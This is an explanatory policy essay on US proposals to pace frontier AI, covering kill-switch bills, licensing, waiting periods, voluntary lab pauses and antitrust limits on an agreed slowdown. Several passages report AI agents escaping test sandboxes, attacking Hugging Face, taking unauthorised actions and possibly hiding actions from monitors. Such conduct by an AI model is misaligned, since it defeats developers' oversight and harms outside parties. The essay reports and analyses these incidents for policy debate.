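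On 30 November, Amodei called for a statute based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a limit on the pace of the frontier as a whole (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest summary. Frontier developers, but not smaller companies, would have to assess a new model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or a model's use inside the company.

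These powers would go further than the approval process Sacks opposes, which covers releases. They would also have applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because a regulator could have stopped the internal use of an unreleased model. Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

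### A waiting period between models

The speed limit is the most original part of the November essay. Amodei distinguishes between using AI to help with research, which every developer does, and full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks today's models can't do this but may be able to soon. Under his proposal, a developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next frontier models. Safety research would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), another partisan account. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself.

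The wait is mainly a precaution against a runaway process that has not started, in which models quickly build their own successors. In an invented example, a model that could build its successor in two weeks would let a company go through 26 generations in a year. If each new model first had to wait 90 days, a generation would take 104 days, and the company would get through three or four. The rule would slow today's developers much less, because building a frontier model now takes months of human work and researchers could carry on with older models during the wait.

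The wait also limits how often a new model can contribute to the next one, but not how much better the next one is. Amodei's fifth principle is meant to deal with large jumps in capability. An agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggests that CAISSI, a federal body that tests AI models, could set the thresholds, but he proposes no values.

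Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the waiting periods are too short and would let the industry "get dangerously close to the line" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). A developer might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of which made a model "much more capable" than the last, so the agency would have to assess the steps' combined effect.

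### Sanders's ban and pause

Others want to ban superintelligence instead of slowing progress toward it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. The signers ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. The statement named no agency or penalty, which made it easier for people who agree on little else to sign.

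Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to write a slowdown into law. In March 2026 he proposed a moratorium on new data centres until Congress enacted safeguards. In September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a broader bill. Sanders told an interviewer, "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but his bill would do more than slow development. In announcing it, he said that when you are racing towards a cliff, you brake rather than "just ease up on the gas pedal".

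*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), the sponsors' summary, describes a bill that would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department was "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and would need approval before deploying it. A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be dissolved (the "corporate death penalty"). The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

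The pause has no fixed length and would continue if a hostile president were slow to staff the department. The industry would therefore have a strong reason to push for quick appointments, and it might not care much who was appointed.

The definitions are a bigger problem. The summary counts a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which today's best models arguably do already. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it more narrowly, as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence'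 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers have reported deception by models in tests for years, so that clause, read literally, could take products off the market, although Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Two months later, it joined the lawsuit asking a court to stop five companies from developing new models.

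### The AI Kill Switch Act and Hugging Face

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have introduced a much narrower bill. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users or shut it down. The bill would apply if developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, and if the company offered it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the detailed rules.

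A company would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The bill lists four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with an instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.

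Only the last requires anyone to suffer a loss, so the government could respond to a near miss that left nobody with damages to claim under tort law. But before it could order a shutdown, the secretary of homeland security would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then determine that an incident had occurred, not merely that one was expected.

The secretary could then order any proportionate action, up to a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the request would count as refused if it got no answer within five days, but the company would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, for defying an order. Fines that large would matter even to a frontier developer, unlike the $1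 million maximum in California's SB 53. The order would not help with copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, since the developer cannot switch them off.

Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the bill on 23 July. But their draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI identified its models' involvement (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The timing may explain why the text fits the incident so badly.

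The attack began during an evaluation, and the bill counts only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. The exception is sensible, because without it a company might have to report every fault its testers found. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents reached another company's live systems, and could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment". OpenAI could answer that the bill attaches no such condition to "other structured testing", and that its agents were still trying to complete the test.

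The bill may also not cover the model involved, because it reaches companies through the systems they offer to others, and OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises both doubts. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), OpenAI said a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. If customers could already use Sol, the government could argue on this point too that the bill applies.

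As introduced, the bill might not cover the incident its sponsors cite to argue for it. Congress could close both gaps fairly easily by covering unreleased models and by ending the testing exception as soon as a system affects anyone outside the company.

### Who has to persuade the judge

In September, three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government act before an incident: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking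 reasonable steps and send auditors to test its products, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard (2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

The senators' draft bill would have applied the negligence standard before an accident instead of after one, so an official would have had the same difficulty as a jury in deciding what reasonable care requires for a new model. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The senators had not settled who would run the tests or how much power the government would have, and they left for the election recess without advancing a bill. Their draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks.

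The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on licensed verifiers, contains a similar emergency power. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of doing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Commerce officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model, and no other agency could halt one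 on its own.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to obey an order before challenging it in court, while Anthropic's draft lets the company continue until the government wins in court. That delay could make the power useless against an agent attack that lasts a weekend. It matters less for a planned release, since a judge would usually have time to hear both sides. Requiring a court order is also the best protection against officials who abuse the power.

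Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that would require independent safety audits before developers release AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, would write the standards that auditors apply (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Developers would also report loss of control over agents and failures of critical safeguards. Testers would check that a system could not modify itself to escape human oversight, and companies would be legally accountable for foreseeable harms, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*.

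How much this would slow developers depends on whether the standards are binding. The libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, welcomes the choice of NIST because its standards are usually voluntary, but Cantwell wants hers to be enforceable. If developers had to pass the audit before releasing a model, the framework would in practice be an approval process.

### Prospects after the election

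The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the new members arrive on 3 January. If it does not, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states impose stricter rules. In the Senate, Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again.

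President Trump is the main obstacle to new rules. In September he said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign any. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate even without a veto. Thune's part in the September talks shows that some Republicans want a law on catastrophic risks. He said Congress could write one without harming America's ability to stay ahead in AI.

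The Sanders bill has far less support than it needs to pass, and Amodei's speed limit is not yet a bill. If Congress passes anything in 2027, it will most likely be a law on testing and incident reports, with some emergency power to stop a model. Such a law might delay particular releases, but it would not set a pace for the industry.

### The case for acting before harm

Amodei's argument for urgency rests on his forecast in September 2026 that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. In December 2026, the families of the people shot at Florida State University in April 2025 were still waiting to learn whether their suits against OpenAI could proceed. Courts could not resolve lawsuits over a 2027 disaster in time to affect the next few generations of models.

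Sacks could answer that the fear of a future judgment can deter developers today. But that fear is weaker if the damage would exceed what a developer could pay, as damage on the scale Amodei forecasts would for most developers.

The forecast is uncertain. It assumes that capabilities will keep growing quickly and that developers will not fix the faults the July attack revealed. Some evidence supports the first assumption. METR, the evaluator working inside Anthropic, found that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The second assumption is harder to judge, because the attack gave every developer a reason to isolate its test agents better. Amodei presents the forecast as a worry rather than a calculation, and he says the damage at Hugging Face was minimal.

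He also claims that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly. That is a good reason to think extra time is more useful now, but it doesn't show that one year, or any number of years, would be enough.

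His speed limit might not provide the extra year. Four 90-day waits, or six 60-day waits, would delay development by about a year only if it stopped during each wait. Most of the extra year would have to come from the capability thresholds, whose values he leaves to an agency.

### Can anyone measure the pace?

Limiting the rate of progress requires a way to measure it, and experts disagree even about progress at Anthropic, which METR has studied from the inside. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to METR's finding. They said Anthropic had removed so much data from the public version that outsiders couldn't check it. They also noted that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' capabilities, so the speed-up may be due more to spending than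 to AI doing the research.

OpenAI has proposed a common metric based on perplexity, which in its usual sense measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Amodei called the proposal a step towards a shared measure. But further training could make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its general prediction of text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss dangerous progress of this kind.

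Supporters can reply that regulators don't need a perfect measure. Regulators can count the days of a waiting period, and several laws already use training compute as a measure. But easily measured quantities are only loosely related to danger. Developers learn to get more from the same amount of compute, and a 90-day wait is the same length whether a model is harmless or dangerous.

### What a delay would cost

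A slowdown could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. To use invented figures, if more capable AI would prevent one in ten of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a slowdown that postponed this by one year would lead to 6 million deaths. It would save more lives than that on average if it also cut the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points (8 million lives), but not if it cut the chance by only 0.05 points (4 million). Nobody can estimate the effect of a slowdown that precisely, so people who weigh the same considerations can honestly reach opposite conclusions.

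Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, replies that people could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and that scientists and businesses are far from getting the full benefit of them. This reduces the harm a slowdown would do but doesn't eliminate it, since some cures may need better models.

The proposals also differ in how much they would limit beneficial uses of AI. Amodei's waiting period would restrict a new model's use in building its successor, but would not by itself stop a hospital or drug company from using the model. The Hyperdimensional essay accepts that humans must stay in control of AI development and supports laws to ensure it, but argues that fear of recursive self-improvement is leading to policies that treat ordinary uses of AI in research as suspect and could ban progress in biomedicine. That objection is stronger against the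 Sanders bill, because a model that is good at designing medicines may also be good at designing pathogens.

### Would developers use the time well?

A slowdown helps only if safety improves while it lasts. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulating models one by one will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams reports their fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that the risk assessments and audits would effectively constrain companies. He says Anthropic already writes one safety document to satisfy California's law and another that it takes more seriously.

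Amodei's proposal addresses part of this worry by exempting safety work from the wait. For two or three months, a company could use its best model for safety work but not to advance capabilities. Anthropic also says it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and will move more than 100 others. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure the results of that work.

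Companies could also use a pause in training to keep building data centres. They would then have far more computing power when the pause ended, and the next model could be a larger advance than any before it. Sanders's data-centre moratorium would reduce that risk, but it would also limit the computing power available to safety researchers and to everyone who uses existing models.

### Would the leading companies benefit?

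Critics of both essays suspect that the largest developers want rules that keep competitors out, a form of regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that when rules are designed for companies with large legal teams, those companies can write the rules and then shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Trump makes nearly the opposite accusation, that the executives are asking for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

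Amodei answered the charge in August, before either essay. Fortune (2026) reported his claim that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act has such a threshold, and the November principles would exempt small companies. A start-up like Argil would therefore avoid most of the burden, though a challenger just below the threshold would not avoid it for long. A limit on pace also tends to protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Anthropic has been near the front and was preparing to go public when Amodei first called for pacing, a tension that Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

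Anthropic's October draft is the better evidence for the critics. It would have overridden state rules on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports, and would have let the government block only the most dangerous models. A month later Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states are free to exceed, and that regulators should be able to stop a training run. He also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone.

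Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks the essay is very good but does not believe Anthropic will act on it. He says the October draft is the only federal bill the company has supported, and it did none of what the essay describes. He wants someone to write the strong bill so that Anthropic has to take a public position on it. The company may soon have to do so on the bills that Lieu and Trahan are now drafting.

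## Whether companies can slow down on their own

Sacks thinks Anthropic can slow down without any of these laws. In his post of 13 September, quoted in Townhall (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that they have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and that, by their own account, their lead is widening. If they demand new rules before slowing down, he will conclude that the call for pacing was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

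The usual view is that a company that pauses alone gives the lead to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's research institute wrote in June that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Felstead (2026) agrees in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. He recalls the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

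### A game between two companies

Suppose two equally capable developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented to show how well each developer does.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore A's better choice whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

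Now suppose that racing exposes a company to lawsuits with an expected cost of d. Racing then brings 4 − d if the other company slows and 1 − d if it races. Slowing brings 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it is better in both cases if d is greater than 1. Each company then slows for its own benefit, whatever its rival does and without an agreement.

So liability could replace coordination if it were large and certain enough. Sacks could add that a reckless company would also lose customers. If that lost business costs c, then c and d together only have to exceed 1. If d is 0.9 and there is no lost business, both companies still race, and each ends up with 0.1 instead of 1.

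Whether actual liability is large enough to slow a company down depends on what the company gains by racing. Suppose it gains $10 billion, and racing adds a 1% chance of a disaster for which victims would have a 50% chance of winning in court. The damages would have to exceed $2 trillion to make the company slow down. A developer that could pay at most $100 billion would slow down only if racing raised its chance of having to pay that much by more than ten percentage points.

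### What the game leaves out

In the game, each company chooses only once, but developers compete month after month. Suppose each company goes slowly until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that races first gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). It comes out ahead only if it values each round less than a third as much as the one before. The threat of a lasting race can therefore sometimes keep rivals slow without lawsuits or a contract.

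This works only if each company can see what the other is doing, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside every developer. It also requires that a company left behind can still retaliate, which it couldn't do if a few months' lead in recursive self-improvement settled the race permanently. Sacks cites Anthropic and OpenAI's widening lead as a reason they have room to slow down. But if self-improvement is widening that lead, each of the two has more to fear from the other.

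The numbers also leave out the executives' fear of a disaster, which should make racing worth less to them. This fear is a stronger reason to stop if a developer mainly worries that its own agents will escape, because stopping removes most of that danger. But if it worries that whoever first builds a certain kind of model will lose control of it, stopping alone mostly changes who builds it first.

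The model makes other simplifications. A company that slows down can still be sued over its existing models, so d is really the extra liability that racing brings. Developers can choose from many speeds, so a penalty too small to stop a race might still slow it a little. There are also more than two developers, and some are abroad, largely beyond the reach of American courts.

Whether a company can pause alone also depends on the size of its lead. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of its lead and a six-week pause nearly half. The waiting period of up to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose could use up the whole lead if no other company observed it.

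### The pauses of 2026

The simple game predicts that no company will slow down alone. In 2026 three companies did so at least six times.

| Company and date | What it held back | Length | Trigger or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, earlier in 2026 | Release of its Muse agent | Several months | To strengthen safety and security |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement-learning training of its latest models | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
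| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date known | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests |
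| Anthropic, November | Start of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |

Zuckerberg cites Meta's delay as his example. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, quotes him as saying that Meta acted because it was "clearly the right thing for people and for us". But Meta delayed a product, which is different from slowing the improvement of its models. Zuckerberg also told his followers that Meta uses most of its computing power for products that meet users' immediate needs rather than for self-improving AI, according to a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline. Meta would therefore lose less than Anthropic or OpenAI from a slower race towards self-improvement. It would also gain ground if those two took his advice and slowed down on their own.

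Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, six days later.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get onto the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and they reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company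 as saying that none of the routes was trivial to exploit without alerting its monitors.

Eleven days were therefore enough to make OpenAI's systems safer, but OpenAI alone decided when they were safe enough. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, disclosed weaknesses they had found in an earlier review of the company's systems. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it relies on, but neither organisation has verified this.

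A company can stop training and still compete with models it has already trained, so customers may not have noticed the pause. On 22 September, two days after it began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra affected customers. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic said in late November that both companies had much more capable models they considered too dangerous to release. The sources did not name the models. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use the model to build its successor.

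Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents it reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company was releasing new models again by September.

The November delay is the only one that Anthropic has presented as part of pacing the frontier. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic will extend the delay if its security and alignment work is not ready, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei says the company acted proactively, not because of a security incident (La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until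 it gets better at detecting misuse. It released two new models on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced these steps.

Some critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and then presented the delay as a matter of principle. The company had already disclosed the postponement in its October prospectus, a month before the essay, and cited protection against theft, so it did not invent the security explanation for the essay. Outsiders still cannot tell whether it would have been ready to start training in November.

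### Did liability cause the pauses, and did rivals gain?

Only Zuckerberg connected a delay with liability, but he gave security as the reason and mentioned liability as a general incentive. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their delays to particular incidents, test results or security work. This is weak evidence that liability played no part, because a company that said it had stopped for fear of lawsuits would be admitting that it knew of a danger, and its lawyers would advise against that.

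OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's summer pause came after models had got out of control. The companies were reacting to failures, whereas deterrence is supposed to work before the first one. The other three delays fit Sacks's theory better, since each company held something back before its model or product had caused any known harm.

There is little evidence that rivals gained when a company paused, and most of it comes from the companies that paused. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the company's September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", and has claimed that holding back the Mythos models probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. OpenAI and Amodei both want rules that would bind their competitors, so they have a reason to emphasise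 how much they lose by acting alone.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic's November delay can't explain that success, because even without the delay, Anthropic would only just have started training the postponed model. If Anthropic loses its position because of the delay, the effect will show in 2027.

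Investors do not seem to have minded the postponement. Anthropic disclosed it before going public on 19 November, when it raised $81.3 billion. Its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei published the essay, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, which cites CNBC. Share prices move for many reasons, but these figures are no evidence that markets punish a developer for a delay of a few weeks.

Sacks is therefore right that developers can stop without permission, at least for days or weeks. None of these pauses shows whether one company could delay for the extra year or two that Amodei thinks safety research needs. Anthropic itself doubts that one could, and in February 2026 it weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Transformer reported the change under the headline *The end of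 voluntary pauses*.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei never explains why he thinks the company would recognise this in time. Amodei also calls the current measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI, and argues that self-regulation cannot be enough because one company that refuses to take part could endanger everyone.

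### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

In the two-company game, both developers would gain from a binding promise to slow down. Sacks suggested one when he told Amodei and Altman that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them to "agree not to build it". But he refuses them any relief from antitrust law, and agreements between leading competitors to withhold a product are among the most suspect under that law.

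Section 1 of the 1890 Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output.

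The government has challenged an agreement about the pace of technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and the companies settled. Amodei wants to delay a danger rather than a safety improvement, as the carmakers allegedly did, but a court might not accept that distinction. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

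A court might be more lenient toward an agreement to slow down if it was meant to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Customers who win an antitrust case collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a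 direct agreement, but one company's failed test still halts another's work. A formal agreement with notification, verification and penalties would be the most effective but would also carry the most legal risk, because those features are evidence of an agreement to limit output.

Companies may lawfully respond to each other's public decisions, since matching a rival's behaviour is not in itself an agreement. OpenAI could announce tomorrow that it will match Anthropic's 14-day wait. The repeated game suggests that such imitation could sometimes last, but either company could abandon it as soon as its lead looked threatened.

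### What the companies may already do, and what Amodei wants

Competitors can already cooperate on much safety work. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers information such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output or business plans. On that reasoning, OpenAI could tell Anthropic how its agents escaped.

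Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has offered to meet any frontier developer that has a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

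Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". His critics are right that he needs no waiver to compare safety tests, but he also wants companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

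Specialists have not settled how antitrust law should treat an agreed slowdown. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat one as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. An earlier Lawfare article by Felstead proposes that the federal antitrust agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not stop a customer or a state from suing.

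### The cartel objection

Federal Trade Commission chair Ferguson, who urged everyone to be suspicious of such requests, has also said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He described his September remarks as personal opinion, but they show that Amodei can expect little help from the agency.

Smaller competitors and opponents of monopoly share his suspicion. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a few companies with similar commercial interests writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* summarizes Hanley and Rao (2026) as calling the request a ruse.

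The American Conservative gives the fullest account of what companies might gain from slowing down together. Developers spend enormous sums to keep up with each other, and OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue. If they all slowed down, each could spend less without fear that a rival would overtake it. The magazine compares this to the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency that let industries write their own codes of competition. It also notes that railways lobbied for published rates so that no member of their cartel could secretly undercut the others, and suggests that embedded evaluators would similarly prevent AI companies from secretly breaking an agreement to slow down.

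The comparison with railways is good because any agreement, whether for safety or profit, needs a way to catch cheats. The two-company game describes a price-fixing cartel equally well. It assumes that both companies do better when both slow down, but it does not specify the reason, which could be that they avoid a disaster or that they save money and charge more. So the companies' enthusiasm for an agreement cannot show that the public would benefit.

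Companies might save less from a slowdown than this objection suggests. Anthropic, for example, reportedly can't cancel most of its contracts for computing power, so it would still be paying for much of that capacity. To prevent the usual cartel behaviour, an exemption could also cover only limits on specified dangerous capabilities, bar companies from discussing prices or existing products, and expire unless officials renewed it. Felstead favours a narrow exemption like this and opposes any general one.

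### A limit set by law

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering the slowdown itself. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with each other, so they would not need an exemption. They may also lobby for the statute together, since the Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not prohibit competitors from jointly seeking a law that would hurt their rivals.

Amodei seems to prefer this route. The American Conservative quotes his September essay as saying that the most effective way to pace AI is to regulate all American frontier companies, because regulation also covers those that would never volunteer. The exemption matters mainly as a substitute while Congress does not act. Ferguson could still complain that a statute protects the leading companies, but officials answerable to voters would set the limit instead of the companies.

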